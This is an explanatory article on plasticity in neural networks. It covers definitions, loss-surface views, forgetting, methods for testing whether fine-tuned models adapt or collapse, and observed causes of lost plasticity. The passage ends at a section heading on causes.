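# Topological plasticity of neural networks: whether trained models adapt or break when fine-tuned, extended, merged or moved to new domains

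## What does it mean for a trained network to be plastic?

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn something new starting from its trained state. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to changes in the connections between nerve cells. Plasticity matters in practice because developers rarely leave a trained network unchanged. They train it further on specialised material, enlarge it, combine it with other networks, or use it on inputs unlike its training data. The network may gain the new ability and keep its old ones, but it may also learn poorly, learn well but forget earlier abilities, or lose most of its abilities after a small further change.

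"Topological plasticity" is not an established term in machine learning. It could refer to a network's wiring, to the landscape of errors that training moves across, or to the shape that data takes inside the network, and studying each one needs different experiments. "Plasticity" alone also has competing definitions, and the same model could count as plastic under one but not under another.

### Parameters, training and the loss surface

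A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training adjusts the parameters but normally leaves the architecture fixed. The architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and which units connect to which.

Training starts from random parameter values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The parameters θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and η, the learning rate, scales the step.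 Pretraining is a long first round of training on broad data. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, often from a new domain (a kind of material with its own regularities, such as legal contracts or chest X-rays).

Treat every possible setting of the parameters as a point on a map, and the loss at that setting as a height. The result is the loss surface. It has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, so pictures of hills and valleys can mislead, but the vocabulary is useful. A basin is a region of settings within which some measured ability stays nearly constant, so that small changes to the parameters do little harm. (A "basin of attraction" is a related but different idea: all the settings from which gradient descent slides to the same low point.)

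Each task has its own loss surface. When fine-tuning begins, the network's weights are unchanged, but the loss surface is now that of the new task. Weights that had a low loss on the old task may be at a high, flat or steep point on the new surface, and much of how fine-tuning proceeds depends on which.

### Three things "topological" could mean

In the most literal sense, a network is plastic if its wiring can change. This structural plasticity is change in which units and connections a network has, as opposed to change in the connections' strengths. Brains have it. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022), a survey of learning rules for nerve cells and brain-like hardware, cites a 2006 experiment that induced a circuit in the neocortex to sprout some connections and prune others. *Epitopological Learning and Cannistraci-Hebb Network Shape Intelligence Brain-Inspired Theory for Ultra-Sparse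 Advantage* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to artificial networks as "epitopological plasticity", which it contrasts with weight plasticity. Its networks keep only about 1% of the possible connections. Between rounds of ordinary training, an algorithm deletes some of these connections and grows the same number elsewhere, based on the pattern of those that remain.

The phrase "topological plasticity" appears in *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026), a single-author theory of mind and memory. There it means that a memory forms when individual connections switch on and decays when they disconnect. These connections are either present or absent, with no adjustable strengths, so the theory has little in common with the networks that developers fine-tune today. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the strengths of connections but not which connections exist, so most fine-tuned models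 would have no topological plasticity if the term meant only rewiring.

A different reading concerns the loss surface. Call G-old the set of parameter settings at which the loss on the old task stays below some acceptable level, and G-new the corresponding set for the new task. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies which shapes are in one piece, so the natural questions are whether the two sets overlap and whether a path can run from the network's current setting to the overlap without leaving G-old. One obstacle is a loss barrier, a rise in loss on the straight line between two trained settings, although a curved path may still avoid it. Another is a trap, a region that gradient descent cannot leave once it has entered. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) uses "topological" in this sense when it describes the loss of plasticity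 as "topological entrapment".

The remaining candidate is the shape of the data as the network represents it. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A dataset then becomes a cloud of points, which may form separate clumps, one for each category, or a ring, as photographs of an object turning through a full circle might. Persistent homology is a mathematical technique for counting such clumps and holes. Some of the work on how this kind of shape survives change comes from neuroscience. In *Topological stability of the hippocampal spatial map and synaptic transience*, Dabaghian (2019) used topological models to study how an animal's internal map of its surroundings can stay stable while the connections that encode it constantly form and disappear, and concluded that such stability may be common. This result comes from models of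 the brain and may not hold for language models, but it shows that a represented shape can persist while the wiring changes.

Wiring and the loss surface, by contrast, are closely tied. Deleting a connection has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero, so training a rewired network explores only the part of the original loss surface where the deleted connections have zero weight. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search for a minimum covers a much smaller space in their sparse networks than in fully connected ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether that space still contains a good route to the new task. The loss-surface reading of plasticity bears most directly on whether a model adapts or breaks, since it concerns the weights that training can reach. Rewiring matters mainly through its effect on which weights are reachable.

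### How researchers define plasticity

The observation that artificial networks can lose the ability to learn dates back to two papers from 2000, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). Precise definitions came later. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues count a network as having lost plasticity when it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. On this definition, plasticity is how good a network's current weights are as a starting point for training. They note that it can make sense to include the optimiser's state, such as its running averages of past gradients, in the starting point. They also note that plasticity loss need not be permanent, because a network may pass through a bad region of weight space and come out again.

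An earlier paper by an overlapping group, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, gives a formula. Take the parameters θ, draw a task at random from a wide family, run the optimiser on it for a fixed number of steps, and record the loss at the end. Plasticity is then

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ\*)],

where θ\* stands for the parameters after those steps, ℓ for the loss on the sampled task, and E for the average over tasks. The baseline b is the loss of some trivial strategy, such as always guessing the mean. To see whether training has cost the network anything, one compares P at a later point in training with P at the random start. The baseline cancels in that subtraction, and a negative result means that the network has become a worse starting point.

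Plasticity differs from capacity because its definition includes the number of training steps. Capacity is the range of functions that an architecture could represent under some setting of its parameters. A network with a billion parameters may have enormous capacity, but if all its units are saturated, meaning that their outputs no longer respond to small changes in their inputs, the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot use that capacity.

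Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the formula to measure the fraction of the starting loss that training removes within a fixed number of steps. This can change which network appears more plastic. For example, if a trained network begins a new task at a loss of 10 and a fresh network begins at 4, and both end at 2, they are tied on final loss. But the trained network scores 0.8 on the fraction removed and the fresh one scores 0.5, so the trained network appears more plastic only because it started at a higher loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp mostly avoid this problem by building each test task around the network's current predictions, which keeps the starting loss roughly constant.

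The choice of reference network matters at least as much as the formula. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compares a pretrained network with a fresh one trained only on the new data, and puts no limit on the number of updates. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) compares a network trained on its tasks one after another with one trained on the data of all the tasks at once. This joint reference is often harder to match, because when the tasks have something in common, a network can do as well as a fresh one and still do worse than one trained on everything together.

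Comparing a pretrained large language model with a randomly initialised one of the same size is a poor test of plasticity. The random model would learn almost nothing useful from a few thousand fine-tuning examples, so almost any pretrained model would count as plastic. Comparing an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through pretraining) with a later one from the same run is more informative, and researchers disagree about which of the two adapts better.

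Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, take a much more general route. Their subject is an agent, any system that receives observations and emits actions, and they define its plasticity as the influence of the observations on the actions:

P = max I(O → A), with the maximum taken over a chosen set of environments.

The quantity I(O → A) is a form of directed information. It sums, over all time steps, how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, given the earlier actions. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed script scores zero.

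This formula does not measure whether the actions are good or whether the agent improves. A network with frozen parameters cannot learn under the optimisation-based definitions, yet it has positive plasticity here as long as its outputs depend on inputs that could have been different. In a fully deterministic environment, every agent scores zero because the observations carry no information. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behaviour, and they sketch a variant that replaces the actions with the agent's internal state, which could include its parameters. They also argue that the usual plasticity experiments fit their scheme, with the experimenter's changes to the data supplying the set of environments.

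That may be right formally, but the definition leaves out performance, which matters most for whether a model adapts or breaks. A model whose parameters change sharply with every batch of data while its outputs become nonsense would score high on the internal variant. A more useful working definition is how well a trained network can still learn something new from its current state, under a fixed training budget. This keeps the performance term, and anyone who reports a result must state the budget and how they measured performance.

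### Fitting new data and generalising from it

"Learn" in that definition covers two abilities. Trainability is the ability to fit new data, measured by how far the loss falls on the training examples. Generalisation is the ability to do well on examples of the new task that were not in the training set. Researchers have used "plasticity" for both. Lyle and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, treat it as a synonym for trainability, while Berariu and colleagues are mainly concerned with generalisation.

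Berariu and colleagues also describe different ways a network can fail to learn. PackNet, a method that freezes some of a network's units after each task to preserve their function, is an extreme example. Eventually no free units remain, and the network cannot fit anything new. In milder cases, the network still reaches full performance but needs far more data or time. They study a subtler case, in which the network fits the new training data perfectly and quickly but does worse on unseen examples than a network trained from scratch.

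Their main experiment, which reproduces a 2019 finding by Ash and Adams, isolates this effect. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. After 350 passes over that half, they trained it for 500 passes over the full training set. The second stage included all the data from the first, so the two stages did not conflict. The network still ended with lower accuracy on test images than an identical network trained on the full set from the start, a gap that training loss alone would not show. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, five to ten passes over the half-set were enough to produce a gap.

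Small language models' performance on unseen material can decline too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) trained a customised T5-small on a sequence of cipher tasks. Without any countermeasure, the model's score on test examples, which measures overlap with the correct text, had fallen to 20% after 50 tasks.

Good trainability is necessary for adaptation but does not guarantee it. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that a network that cannot make effective updates will fail on the new task altogether, while one that updates freely may still fail to generalize to unseen cases. A fixed budget makes trainability harder to judge, because a slow learner and a network that cannot learn may show much the same loss after a short run.

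### Gaining the new, keeping the old

Stability is how well a network keeps its earlier abilities while it learns something new. A large loss of those abilities through training on new material is called catastrophic forgetting. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) treats "memory stability" and "learning plasticity" as separate aspects of performance, each with its own measures.

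Chaudhry and colleagues proposed two such measures for classifiers that learn tasks in sequence. Forgetting is the network's best earlier accuracy on an old task minus its current accuracy on that task. Suppose accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after the network learns it, rises to 0.8 after a second task, and then falls to 0.6 and 0.5 after two more. Forgetting is then 0.3. Comparing the final accuracy only with the original 0.7 would give 0.2 and miss the improvement from the second task. Intransigence is the accuracy of the jointly trained reference network on a new task minus the accuracy of the network that learned in sequence. Either measure can be negative, which means that learning one task has helped with another.

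The two measures together give four possible outcomes. The table uses invented figures, in which the model scored 0.80 on the old task before fine-tuning and a good reference model scores 0.90 on the new one.

| | Keeps the old abilities | Loses the old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains the new ability** | Adapts (old 0.79, new 0.88) | Overwrites (old 0.35, new 0.89) |
| **Fails to gain it** | Resists (old 0.80, new 0.55) | Collapses (old 0.10, new 0.12) |

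Both measures are continuous, so the borders between the cells depend on how large a drop one chooses to count as a loss. Collapse, in the strict sense, is an abrupt, broad loss of ability after a small further change to the model, so a gradual decline on both tasks does not qualify.

The clearest examples of collapse come from Hopfield networks, a much simpler kind of network that stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern from a fragment of it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* describes how such a network can store and retrieve its memories almost perfectly up to a maximum number, but a few more patterns can destroy its ability to retrieve any of them. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* reports that a network of this family whose connections gradually decay can keep learning indefinitely, with its recent memories stable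 at any given moment. In the table's terms, the decay turns collapse into overwriting. However, overloading a small memory is very different from fine-tuning a language model, so the Hopfield case proves only that sudden, total failure is possible in principle.

Researchers often present the two axes as a forced choice, the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) write that a brain or machine with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it had encoded, while one with too much stability cannot encode new material efficiently. The trade-off appears in many experiments. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that strengthening the penalty for departing from what the network has already learned reduces forgetting but raises intransigence.

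A model can do well on both stability and plasticity or badly on both, so the table needs those two cells as well as the ones for models that overwrite or resist. But Chaudhry and colleagues usually see a strong negative correlation between forgetting and intransigence, and they interpret it as a sign that the network has run out of capacity or that the training method is failing to use the capacity it has.

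The loss surface makes those two explanations concrete. If G-old and G-new do not overlap, no setting of the parameters does both tasks acceptably, and the trade-off is unavoidable for that architecture. If they do overlap, fine-tuning can still miss the overlap. A barrier or a trap may block the path, or the path may be open but the optimiser may go elsewhere, because a loss computed only on new data does not rise when an old ability disappears. This last failure can happen even when the network's ability to learn is intact, whenever developers fine-tune only on new data and nothing in the training objective protects old abilities.

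Some authors call a network plastic simply because it changes easily, and the phrase "too much plasticity" in Mermillod and colleagues makes sense only with that meaning. A model that lost its earlier abilities at every round of fine-tuning would then count as extremely plastic. The working definition above also allows this, because it does not mention old tasks. Losing plasticity is also different from forgetting. Joudaki and colleagues stress that performance on past tasks may remain intact while the ability to learn future ones declines. A method that raises plasticity may therefore make forgetting worse, and only a separate test of the old abilities can show whether it has.

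## How can one test whether a model adapts or breaks?

An ordinary evaluation scores a model's answers at one moment, and that isn't enough to measure plasticity. Schulz (2026) points out in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* that two models with the same answers get the same score, even if the next round of training would change one far more than the other. An experimenter therefore has to change the model and measure what happens, using a series of new tasks, a short training run on a disposable copy, a full fine-tuning, or random noise. These tests detect different problems, and none of them separates all four outcomes in the table above.

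### Recording how a model learns each task

The most direct test is to train a network on a series of tasks and record how well it learns each one with a fixed amount of training. If the tasks are equally hard, a decline in performance over the series means the network has lost plasticity. Artificial tasks can be designed to be equally hard. In one experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, assigned new random labels after a fixed number of steps, and continued training without resetting the weights. Because random labels contain no pattern, each new set is as hard to learn as the last.

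Natural tasks offer no such guarantee. A model that learns Japanese more slowly than it learned French may have lost plasticity, or Japanese may simply be harder for it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, use a measure that subtracts the model's score on each task just before it trains on that task. Write a(t, i) for the score on task i after training on tasks 1 to t. The average gain over T tasks is then

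(1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [a(i, i) − a(i − 1, i)], summed from i = 2 to T.

Subtracting the starting score corrects for a head start but not for differences in difficulty. Averaging the gains can also hide a trend, since gains of 30, 20 and 10 points have the same mean as three gains of 20. A classifier often has no output for categories it has not yet been trained on, so its starting score on them means little. Kim and colleagues measured gains of more than 80 points that came mostly from adding new outputs.

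### Training a copy and discarding it

A probe task avoids the problem of unequal difficulty because the experimenter can give the same task to every checkpoint. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, models train on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. At the end of each cycle of eight, the experimenters copy the model and train the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recording the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) every 95 steps. They then discard the copy and resume the main run, which never includes Vietnamese, so the language is new to the model at every probe. One probe per cycle adds an eighth to the computation needed for training.

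The area under the validation-loss curve, or AUC, summarises each probe in one number. A low AUC means that the loss fell early. The change since the first cycle, in per cent, is

100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1),

where AUC_k is the area after cycle k. A positive value means worse probe performance than after the first cycle. The table gives invented losses for three checkpoints of one model, measured at the start of the probe, at each quarter and at the end. The AUC here is the average height of the curve, with straight lines between the points.

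| Checkpoint | Start | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | End | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cycle 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.825 | 0 |
| After cycle 10 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.938 | +4.0% |
| After cycle 20 | 3.20 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 2.65 | 2.60 | 2.800 | −0.9% |

For cycle 10, the calculation gives 100 × (2.938 / 2.825 − 1) = 4.0. The copy reached the same final loss as before but took longer, so comparing only final losses would have missed the slowdown. In cycle 20, the AUC is slightly better than in the first cycle, even though the loss fell by only 0.6 and finished higher. The checkpoint started with a lower loss, perhaps because training on other languages had helped with Vietnamese, and this outweighed the effect of slower learning on the AUC. Anyone who publishes an AUC should therefore publish the loss curves too.

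The curves also show how learning fails. Lyle and colleagues distinguish an early plateau at a high loss, where the optimiser is stuck, from a shallow slope, where it progresses slowly. In their own probe, they train a copy of the network every 5,000 steps of the main run, for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions. They use random functions because earlier knowledge helps little with them. But a network can only memorise random targets, so this probe measures trainability and not generalisation.

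This kind of probe does not detect forgetting, because the experimenter discards the copy without testing its old abilities. A probe in one domain may also be a poor guide to others. For example, a model that learns Vietnamese slowly may learn to handle legal contracts quickly.

### Choosing a reference

The percentage above compares a model with an earlier version of itself. One can also run the same probe on a freshly initialised network, but small details of the setup can bias that comparison. Lyle and colleagues chose 2,000 steps because fresh networks could solve the task in that many. They also centred the targets on the trained network's average output. Fresh networks produce outputs near zero, so targets near zero would have favoured them.

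For pretrained language models, beating a fresh network is too weak a test. Suppose a model's AUC on a new language (lower is better) is 0.85 times that of a fresh network at one checkpoint and 0.92 times at a later one. Both checkpoints beat the fresh network, but the later one adapts less well. The model can instead be compared with an earlier checkpoint or with a control copy trained differently.

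Schulz trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on a text game with rewards. One copy's rewards depended on its own answers, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copy with control over its rewards then learned a new task faster. This result alone could mean that control had helped one twin or that the lack of it had harmed the other. A third group of copies, which had no reward training, learned about as fast as the twins without control, so the difference was mostly a benefit to the copies with control. A gap between two checkpoints of a language model is ambiguous in the same way, and comparing both with a copy that skipped the training can help resolve it.

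### Measuring what the model has kept

Retention tests measure old abilities before and after fine-tuning. For a series of T tasks, the usual measure is backward transfer, the average of a(T, i) − a(i, i) over all tasks but the last, where a(j, i) is the score on task i after training on task j. A negative value means forgetting. Backward transfer compares the final score on each task with the score just after learning it, while the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues uses the best earlier score.

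A model's average score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of a 77-million-parameter language model by about one part in 100,000, then trained the original and the altered copy on identical data for 200 more steps. Starting from one checkpoint, the two models gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions on a test of physical common sense, although both scored 56.0%. Starting from a later checkpoint, they gave the same answers to every question. A laboratory testing what fine-tuning changed should compare individual answers and repeat the runs to learn how many would have changed anyway.

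A low score also does not prove that the knowledge has gone. The output layer of a network turns its internal representation into an answer, and later training can put the two out of step. Kim and colleagues therefore measure forgetting in three ways:

- They score the model as it stands, which is what a user would experience.
- They freeze the rest of the network and train a new classifier on its internal representation, which shows how much is recoverable.
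- They check how well the representation separates the categories without any classifier, for example by clustering.

In the small language models tested, the first measure often indicated severe forgetting, the second very little, and the third something in between. Retraining only the output layer recovered 96–99% of the gap to joint training in models that had used replay of old data or similar safeguards, and about three quarters of it in models with plain sequential fine-tuning. A user would get the recovered performance only after someone had done this retraining.

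Tests of retention should also report performance on the new task, because a model that hardly changes will keep its old abilities. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open models of about a billion parameters at a range of learning rates and plotted fine-tuning loss against the average score on six general tasks throughout each run. At equal fine-tuning loss, the runs with higher learning rates had retained less of their general ability. However, the plots use training loss, so they do not show which run would do best on unseen examples of the new task.

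### Adding noise to the parameters

Noise tests involve no new task at all. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, replace the parameters θ with

θ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, γ²Σ).

N is the normal distribution. Σ is the spread of the parameters at random initialisation, so each group of weights receives noise in proportion to its original scale. γ sets the overall size of the noise. The experimenter raises γ step by step and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary web text. Running the test on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining shows whether longer pretraining makes a model more fragile.

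Noise also gives a rough estimate of sharpness. The exact calculation needs second derivatives, which Rofin and colleagues consider infeasible to compute for large models, so they add a fixed amount of noise and measure how far the model's predicted probabilities shift. They checked this estimate against true sharpness on a 14-million-parameter model.

Noise tests measure only stability, since the model learns nothing, and they can make a model look safer than it is. A network with a billion parameters can move in a billion independent directions, and random noise is very unlikely to hit the few that do the most harm. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared steps of the same length in random directions, in the directions taken by fine-tuning, and in a worst direction found by deliberate search. For one 7-billion-parameter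 model and one safety test, the paper concluded with 99% confidence that noise of a given size did no harm in more than 90% of directions. Yet a short step in the worst direction destroyed every ability measured. Fine-tuning on data similar to the model's earlier training behaved much like noise, while fine-tuning on less familiar data did harm at shorter distances. Resistance to noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will survive fine-tuning on unfamiliar material.

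### Telling decline from collapse

In an invented example, two models, A and B, are each fine-tuned on the same new task in three runs. The update size is the distance between the fine-tuned and original parameters, scaled so that the smallest update is 1.

| Update size | A: new task | A: old tasks | B: new task | B: old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
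| 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Model A gains the new ability but steadily loses performance on the old tasks, by about 0.1 for each unit of update. Model B gains the new ability with almost no loss on the old tasks up to an update of size 2, but by size 4 it has lost both the new ability and its performance on the old tasks.

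A laboratory that tested only updates of size 2 would prefer B on every count and have no warning that its score drops sharply with larger updates. One that tested only size 4 would know that B had lost 0.70 on the old tasks, but not whether the loss was gradual or sudden. If the decline had been steady, B would have scored about 0.45 at size 2, but it scored 0.78. A single run can show how much a model has lost, but collapse means that the loss sets in suddenly as the update grows, so testing for it requires measurements on both sides of the drop.

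Even three sizes are not enough to tell a collapse from a steep but gradual decline, because doubling the update is a large change. The next step is to test sizes in between. If B scores 0.45 on the old tasks at size 3, the decline is gradual. If it scores 0.77 at size 3 and 0.12 at size 3.2, it is fair to call the drop a collapse.

Larger updates often come from higher learning rates, and a rate that is too high can by itself make training diverge. The experimenter should therefore try to move the weights the same distance with a lower rate and more steps. If the model then survives, the training recipe caused the earlier failure, not the distance. The type of score also matters. Chen and colleagues found sharp edges mainly with pass/fail scoring, while measures based on probabilities changed smoothly.

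Chen and colleagues get a series of scores without further training by testing many points on the straight line that runs from a model's original parameters through its fine-tuned ones and beyond. But fine-tuning does not follow a straight line, so a drop in score along it may be a loss barrier that real training would go around.

### What can distort the results

Transfer can look like plasticity when earlier learning happens to help with the probe. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, the smallest model had a Vietnamese AUC of 3.03 after training on English alone and 3.08 after Russian alone. This 1.7% difference came from the choice of language, and such differences often obscured the small effect being measured. The study therefore took its extra probes only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree.

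Schulz corrects for head starts by measuring each copy's gain from its own starting score. This can overcorrect, because a copy that starts near the maximum score has little left to gain. Testing on several probe domains, some close to the earlier training and some far from it, is a better safeguard than any one formula.

A learning rate tuned on an early checkpoint may be too high for a later one, which will then look fragile. Tuning the rate for each checkpoint is closer to what developers do, but the checkpoints then undergo different amounts of change. Springer and colleagues tested both fixed and tuned rates, and describe three possible patterns. If the best rate stays constant as pretraining continues, performance on both new and old tasks eventually gets worse. If it falls slowly, performance may improve on new tasks while declining on old ones. If it falls quickly, both improve. Results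 for a range of rates show which pattern applies.

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds, so a later public checkpoint has both seen more data and been trained at a lower rate. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained their own small models on different amounts of data, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

If a probe inherits Adam's running averages from earlier training, a fault in the optimiser may look like a fault in the weights. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With common settings, the first average adapts faster than the second. When the task changes abruptly, the gradients jump, and for a while Adam divides a large new number by a small old one, producing steps that can wreck the network. This happened to a network that Lyle and colleagues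 trained to memorise digit labels, and different Adam settings prevented it. Starting each probe with a fresh optimiser removes this risk, but the result then applies only to developers who also start with a fresh one.

**Weight scale.** In some networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the outputs unchanged but alters how fast the network trains. Schulz standardises these scales before the test, which suits his question about other effects of earlier training. A laboratory testing how a real checkpoint will respond to fine-tuning should keep its original scales, since badly scaled weights may be part of the problem.

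A test domain may not be new to the model, because web-scale training data contains a little of almost everything. A model that already knows the domain well has little to gain from further training and appears to resist adaptation, while one that knows it partly may learn it quickly and appear highly plastic. The best check is to search the training data, but this is possible only if the developers have published it. Otherwise, the tester can use invented material or texts written after the data was collected.

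### A protocol for an open model

The following procedure would suit a model of about a billion parameters with public checkpoints and training data, such as OLMo-1B. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but it is important to fix them before the first run.

1. Choose three new domains that are absent from the training data, and a broad set of tests for old abilities. Score every test both as pass/fail and by the probability of the correct answer.
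2. Set a target for each new domain, using the best score that another checkpoint or another open model of similar size reaches with the same data. The reference must not start from the weights under test, or it would share their weaknesses. The new-task cut-off is 80% of the way from the original score to that target. The retention cut-off is 95% of the original score on old tasks, after subtracting what guessing would earn.
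3. Copy only the weights and give each copy a fresh optimiser. Fine-tune on a fixed number of tokens at eight learning rates, each double the last, with three random seeds. For three domains this makes 72 runs.
4. Record the new-task curve, the old-task scores and the distance from the original parameters throughout each run.
5. Wherever scores drop sharply between neighbouring update sizes, add runs in between until the sizes differ by no more than 10%. Then repeat the drop at half the learning rate.
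6. Add random noise of the same sizes to the original model, and retrain only the output layer of any copy that has lost old abilities. The noise shows whether the direction of the update did the harm, and the retraining shows how much is recoverable.

| Outcome | Result that would count |
|---|---|
| Adapts | At two or more neighbouring learning rates, every seed meets both cut-offs |
| Overwrites | Some runs meet the new-task cut-off, but none of these keeps the old abilities, and old scores fall gradually as updates grow |
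| Resists | No run meets the new-task cut-off within the budget, while old abilities stay above theirs at all but the largest updates |
| Collapses | An increase of 10% or less in update size costs the model more than half its score on the new task and on most old tests, in every seed and at the lower learning rate |

With a target of 0.90, the hypothetical model A overwrites, because it passes the new-task cut-off of 0.80 only at size 4, where it has lost half its old score. Model B adapts at size 2 and may collapse before size 4, which the extra runs in step 5 would settle. A model can therefore receive two verdicts, and its report should state the update size at which the verdict changes. If a model resists, a longer run will show whether it learns slowly or has stopped learning. A gradual decline on both old and new tasks fits none of the four rows, so the laboratory should report it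 as a gradual decline.

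## Why can a network stop being able to learn?

A probe can show that a network has lost plasticity, but not why. The trained network has the same architecture as a fresh one, so the cause must lie in its parameter values or in the optimiser. Researchers have proposed several causes, but most of them appear together in the same failing networks, which makes it hard to tell causes from symptoms.

### The demonstrations

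Psychologists noticed the problem first. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes several papers from the early 2000s that trained small networks on a set of examples, then enlarged the set and continued training. The networks ended with a higher error on the added examples than on the original ones, even after the same number of passes. Work on modern networks was harder to interpret. Chaudhry and colleagues, for example, gave their network new outputs for every task, and very little loss of plasticity remained when they removed the old ones.

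The same researchers then produced the fullest demonstration so far, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, the network learns to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 categories yield about half a million pairs, and the order is random, so later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones. The network makes 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then labels 200 images that it has not seen. It keeps its weights from one task to the next, except those of the two output units, which are reset each time.

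On early tasks, the networks labelled up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Dohare and colleagues report a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were still learning something. Networks trained at the highest of the three learning rates shown did best on the first two tasks but later fell below the linear network. At the lower rates, accuracy rose at first and then declined.

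A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The network began with five categories and received five more at each stage. It kept training on all the earlier ones, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Because the task gets harder as categories are added, the experimenters compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same categories. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 categories. With all 100, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch.

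The failure was worse in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm also used to train language models on human feedback. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Even when the task stays the same, an agent's training data shifts as it learns, because moving differently leads it into different situations.

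Making a network larger reduces the loss of plasticity but does not prevent it. On a series of tasks that each shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits differently, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 lost some. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks.

### Silent units, narrow representations and large weights

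One of several changes inside the failing networks was a growing number of dormant units. Many networks use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU that outputs zero for every input contributes nothing, and its incoming weights receive no gradient. The number of units active less than 1% of the time rose rapidly in the CIFAR-100 experiment, and most units in the walking robot's network became dormant.

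The rank of the representation also fell. Rank is the number of independent features a layer computes. Two units that always rise and fall together count as one feature. Researchers use an effective rank that ignores negligible features. A common version is the number of the largest singular values (the strengths of the independent directions in a layer's outputs) needed to reach 99% of their total. A layer of four units with strengths of 60, 39.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an effective rank of 2.

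The robot's weights also grew steadily throughout training. Large weights can leave the loss surface steep in some directions and almost flat in others, which slows gradient descent. A penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. However, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same penalty did not preserve plasticity on its own version of that benchmark. In the robot's walking task, the penalty made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on good behaviour. Weight growth therefore seems to contribute to loss of plasticity in some settings, but stopping it does not reliably solve the problem.

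### Which of these are causes?

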